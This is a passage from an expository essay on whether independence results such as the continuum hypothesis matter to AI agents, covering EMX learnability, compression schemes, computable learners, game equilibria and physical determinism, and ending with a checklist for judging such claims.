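| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351. Forecasting 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 10 percent every time about 0.09.

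The stated probabilities were still useful for ranking the problems. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given a probability of at least 75 percent, and 5 of the other 70.

These figures rest on only nine successes, and some of the proofs use related arguments. The model also chose the problems and kept only those it rated itself likely to solve, so the experiment does not show how accurate its lower probabilities are. Khaitan and colleagues checked all the proofs in Lean, but a few assume geometric facts that Lean's mathematical library does not yet contain.

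## Checking whether an independent statement matters to learning, prediction or action

Researchers have found problems in learning theory, game theory and physics whose answers depend on axioms beyond ZFC. Whether these results matter to an agent depends on what each problem allows it to observe and do. An agent makes finitely many observations and takes finitely many actions, and CH is about arbitrary sets of real numbers, so it is not obvious how the agent's success could depend on CH.

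### A learning problem that ZFC does not settle

The best-known example is in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017). The version published in 2019, *Learnability can be undecidable*, introduces the problem with the task of choosing an advertisement for a website. Each ad appeals to a certain set of people, and the goal is to pick the ad whose audience visits the site most often. Future visitors are unknown, so the choice must be based on a sample of visitors.

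The general problem is called EMX learning, for "estimating the maximum". It involves a set X of possible observations, a family F of subsets of X, and an unknown probability distribution P on X. The learner sees m independent draws from P and must choose a set in F whose probability is close to the highest possible. F is learnable if, for any positive ε and δ, there are a sample size m and a function from samples of that size to sets in F such that, whatever P is, the chosen set's probability is within ε of the highest possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

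In the case that ZFC leaves open, X is the real line and F consists of all its finite subsets. Ben-David and colleagues consider only distributions that put all their probability on countably many points. Finite sets can then have probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the learner has to find a finite set that very probably contains the next draw.

### From learning to compression

Ben-David and colleagues translate the problem into a game for two cooperating players. Alice receives a finite set S of points from X and sends some of them to Bob. Bob must then name a finite set that contains all of S. The question is whether Alice can always succeed by sending at most d points, however large S is.

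If X is the set of whole numbers, one point is enough. Alice sends the largest number n in S, and Bob names all the numbers from 0 to n.

If X has size aleph-1, two points are enough. Well-order X so that each point has only countably many predecessors, and for each point choose a way to number its predecessors with whole numbers. Alice sends x, the last point of S in this order. She also sends whichever of the other points in S has the highest number in x's numbering. Bob names x and all its predecessors up to that number. Similarly, three points are enough for aleph-2, four for aleph-3, and so on.

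One point is not enough for aleph-1. Suppose it were, and let B(x) be the finite set that Bob names when he receives x. Choose a countably infinite subset C of X. C and the sets B(x) for x in C together contain only countably many points, so some point z in X lies outside all of them. If Alice's set is {x, z} with x in C, she cannot send x, because B(x) does not contain z. She must therefore send z, and B(z) must contain x. B(z) must then contain every point of C, which is impossible because B(z) is finite and C is infinite. A similar argument shows that two points are not enough for aleph-2, and so on. Ben-David and colleagues note a close connection with Freiling's principle, the basis of his dart argument.

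A compression scheme can be used to build a learner. After m draws, the learner combines Bob's answers to every message of at most d of those draws. If one more draw is made, Alice could compress all m + 1 draws to d of them, and the learner's set contains the last draw unless it is one of those d. Each of the m + 1 draws was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the set misses the last draw is at most d/(m + 1). If CH is true, d is 2, so this chance is at most 1 percent after 199 draws.

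Conversely, a learner provides a compression scheme:

1. Suppose that a learner with m draws comes within 1/3 of the best result at least 2/3 of the time. Let S have more than 3m/2 points, and make them all equally likely.
2. For some sample, the learner's set then contains more than 2/3 of S. The sample has at most m points, which is less than 2/3 of S, so the learner's set contains some point x of S that is not in the sample.
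3. Alice can leave out x, because Bob can recover it by applying the learner to every sample from the remaining points.
4. Alice repeats this until at most 3m/2 points are left. Bob needs to know how many points she started with, but the limits on compression hold even if he does.

The finite sets of real numbers are therefore learnable exactly when the continuum is smaller than aleph-ω. ZFC does not settle this, because forcing can make the continuum aleph-17 or aleph-(ω+1).

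So CH implies that these sets are learnable, but they can also be learnable if CH is false. CH is equivalent to the existence of a two-point scheme for the real numbers. If Martin's Maximum is true, the continuum is aleph-2 and a three-point scheme exists. Every candidate axiom discussed earlier that fixes the size of the continuum makes it aleph-1 or aleph-2, so they all imply that these sets are learnable.

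In ordinary two-label classification, learnability depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. To show that it is at least d, it is enough to exhibit d points and finitely many functions. Ben-David and colleagues proved that no quantity that can be checked in this way determines EMX learnability. Their proof compares two models with the same real numbers. The continuum is larger than aleph-ω in the first, and CH is true in the second. Both models have the same finite sets of real numbers, but the class of these sets is EMX learnable only in the second.

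### What happens when the learner is a program

The definition of EMX learning allows the learner to be any function, computable or not. The scheme for aleph-1 uses the axiom of choice to well-order the real numbers and to number the predecessors of each one, but the axiom gives no instructions that a program could follow to do either.

Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, proved that no Borel measurable function can learn the finite sets of real numbers. The argument is simplest for continuous functions. Suppose Alice drops one number from each set of m + 1 real numbers and sends Bob the rest, and her message depends continuously on the set. Moving the numbers slightly cannot change whether she drops the smallest, the second smallest or another. Any set of m + 1 numbers can be moved to any other without two numbers meeting, so she always drops the number in the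 same position, for example the largest. Infinitely many sets then produce the same message, and Bob's finite answer cannot contain them all. Borel functions are continuous on a large enough part of the space for a similar argument to work. Hart suggests that the paper's title should be "EMX-learning is impossible".

A program that reads real numbers as endless strings of digits can use only finitely many digits before it produces each part of its output, so it computes a Borel function. Therefore, no program can solve this learning problem, whether or not CH is true.

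Computers also store observations as finite strings, and there are only countably many of those. A learner can list all the strings and, after m draws, output every string up to the drawn one that is furthest down the list. The chance that the next draw falls outside this set is at most 1/(m + 1), and the proof needs neither CH nor the axiom of choice. Hart describes the same scheme for rational numbers but leaves open whether it is useful. The set may be enormous, and the definition of EMX learning does not penalise its size.

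In 2020 Sushant Agarwal, Ben-David and others added computability to the definition of learnability for classification, requiring both the learner and the classifiers it produces to be computable. They showed that a finite VC dimension then no longer guarantees learnability. If a program describes the hypothesis class, whether a computable learner exists is an arithmetical question, so CH cannot affect the answer.

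In the title of the published paper, "undecidable" means independent of ZFC. In *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, Taylor (2019) uses "independent" instead, to avoid confusion with questions that no Turing machine can answer. In a press release, the University of Waterloo (2019) said that "no mathematical method would ever be able to tell" whether an AI tool could handle a given task in the model. The theorem is much narrower, since it concerns particular families of sets, and a further axiom such as CH settles the case of the real line. For a countable set X, ZFC alone proves that its finite subsets are learnable.

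### Choosing strategies in games

In *An Undecidable Statement Regarding Zero-Sum Games*, Fey uses CH to construct a game. Two players each pick a number between 0 and 1, and the player whose number comes later in the well-ordering from Freiling's argument wins 1 from the other. If CH is true, each number has only countably many predecessors in this ordering. Suppose both players pick at random from the whole interval. Whatever number one player has, the other's number comes later with probability 1, so each player expects to lose 1. Their expected payoffs add up to −2, although their actual payoffs always add up to 0.

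This again depends on a set of pairs that is not measurable. If the payoff is bounded and measurable as a function of both numbers together, the expected payoffs add to 0. Fey also shows that a different assumption consistent with ZFC rules out all games of this kind. Nobody could play the game in practice, because no program can determine which of two real numbers comes later in such an ordering.

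In 2025, Yehuda Levy studied a different problem involving Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose a game's payoffs depend on a real number x through a Borel function, and the game has an equilibrium for every x. Levy asked whether one can choose an equilibrium for each x so that the choice is universally measurable, meaning measurable for every probability distribution on x.

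*Universally Measurable Sets and Correlated Equilibria* (Zoble, 2026) reports Levy's answer, which is that such a choice is always possible exactly when every set of real numbers that can be defined in both of two forms is universally measurable. The forms are "there is a real y such that for every real z …" and "for every real y there is a real z such that …". If V = L, some of these sets are not measurable, so some families of games have no measurable choice of equilibria. Martin's Maximum and projective determinacy each imply that all of these sets are universally measurable.

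CH does not settle Levy's question. Forcing can make CH true without adding real numbers or changing which of these definable sets are measurable. So there are models of CH in which measurable choices always exist, but they do not always exist in L, where CH is also true. An agent needs an equilibrium only for the games it plays, not for uncountably many games at once. For a finite game with rational payoffs, a program can compute an equilibrium to any accuracy.

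Zoble found a similar problem with correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator chooses strategies at random and privately recommends one to each player. One definition requires that no player can gain on average by replacing the recommendations according to a measurable rule. Another requires that, with probability 1, each recommendation is a best response given what it reveals about the other player. The definitions agree when payoffs are Borel functions, but ZFC does not settle whether they agree for a somewhat wider class of functions.

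If V = L, there is a function f such that any Borel rule for guessing f(x) from x is correct with probability 0 when x is random. Suppose a player receives a recommendation that includes x. Following the recommendation earns 0, and naming f(x) instead earns 1. Naming f(x) is therefore better for every x, but no Borel rule does so with positive probability. The recommendations satisfy the first definition but not the second.

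### Determinism in physics

*Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) argues that whether a physical theory is deterministic can depend on the axioms of set theory. The paper compares V = L with projective determinacy rather than CH with its negation.

One example is an equation for heat flow in a square, with an extra term that acts only at points (x, y) where x comes before y in L's well-ordering of the real numbers. If V = L, this region is not measurable, so the integrals in the standard formulation are undefined. Under projective determinacy, the same formula defines a measurable region, and the standard theory of the equation applies. Clarke-Doane presents this as a possible law and does not claim that any actual material obeys it.

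Another example is an infinite lattice of spins, each pointing up or down, with fixed forces and a fixed rule for updating the spins. The starting state encodes an infinite tree, and an observer reads spins along a path that keeps extending. An input is robust if, for some starting state compatible with it, every such path eventually gives only "up". The set of robust inputs is universally measurable under projective determinacy but not under V = L. But the spins never change, and the difficulty does not arise for any finite part of the lattice. Clarke-Doane himself calls the result a coding theorem and does not connect it to ordinary laboratory procedures.

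He also considers rotating black holes, where spacetime can extend continuously past an inner horizon. Many mathematical descriptions of an extension agree close to the horizon, and one might want a rule that picks one description from each group that agrees. A projective rule exists if V = L, but not under projective determinacy. ZFC alone proves that no such rule is universally measurable. These rules would choose between descriptions of the same extension near the horizon, rather than between different futures.

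The formulas behind such results can look ordinary. For example, there is a polynomial p of degree 7 with integer coefficients for which ZFC does not settle whether this function is Lebesgue measurable:

f(x) = inf_y sup_z inf_n sup_k p(x, y, z, n, k)

Here y and z range over the real numbers, n ranges over the whole numbers, and k stands for 70 whole-number variables.

None of Clarke-Doane's three examples depends on CH, because they concern definable sets of real numbers, which stay the same when forcing makes CH true without adding real numbers. He also acknowledges that he has not yet shown that any familiar physical argument depends on the choice between V = L and projective determinacy. The closest precedent he knows of is Ilijas Farah and Menachem Magidor's 2012 theorem that ZFC does not settle whether certain hidden-variable models of quantum spin exist. Their theorem does not imply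 that experiments would give different frequencies under different axioms.

### What an agent can observe and compute

An agent's observations and actions are finite strings, so whole numbers can encode them. What a given program does with given observations is therefore an arithmetical fact. Forcing cannot change arithmetical facts, and adding CH or its negation to ZFC does not make any more of them provable. This part of the argument requires no assumptions about physics.

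The agent's success also depends on which observations it receives, so the argument needs a premise about the world. Suppose a program can compute the probability of each possible next observation from the agent's past observations and actions. Then "the agent reaches its goal within 1,000 steps with probability above 0.9" is a statement about a finite calculation. The claim that the agent eventually reaches its goal with probability above 0.9 is also arithmetical. If physics is computable in this sense, the agent's chances are the same whether CH is true or false.

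The argument still works with a weaker premise than computability. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that some familiar equations can have uncomputable solutions from computable starting data, but formulas of arithmetic can still define these solutions. The argument also holds if a constant of nature is an uncomputable real number, because forcing does not change the truth of statements that mention a fixed real number and quantify only over whole numbers. Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem extends this to some laws that quantify over real numbers.

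The premise fails if a law makes observations depend on CH itself, as in the proposed extension of Solomonoff induction. An agent predicting such observations would benefit from the right belief about CH, but any finite record of them would also be the output of some program.

Clarke-Doane objects to restricting physics to computable choices because determinism concerns what the world is like, not what people can compute or measure. This objection is reasonable if the question is whether a theory is deterministic, but it does not show that an agent's success depends on set theory, because success depends on observations and actions. He grants that no finite experiment can survey all real numbers, and that a simulation's failure to converge would not directly favour V = L or projective determinacy.

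Independent arithmetical statements can matter more. The success of a plan that works only if a certain busy beaver machine never halts may depend on a fact that ZFC cannot prove. If the plan has a deadline, only the machine's behaviour up to that time matters, and a long enough computation would determine it.

CH can also be part of an agent's task. An AI system that helps set theorists needs to know which theorems assume CH, but whether a statement follows from given axioms is an arithmetical question.

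### A checklist

Anyone who reads that an AI question "depends on the continuum hypothesis" can ask:

1. **Which theory leaves the question open?** A stronger theory may answer it.
2. **Is the answer equivalent to CH?** It may depend instead on whether the continuum is below aleph-ω, or on whether certain definable sets are measurable.
3. **What do the quantifiers range over?** If they range only over whole numbers, CH cannot change the answer.
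4. **Does the problem need exact real numbers?** See whether the result survives when the inputs are finite strings.
5. **Can the learner or strategy be any function?** Check whether a program, or at least a Borel function, could do the same job.
6. **What would the agent observe or achieve differently?** If the difference requires an unusual law of physics, ask what evidence there is for that law.
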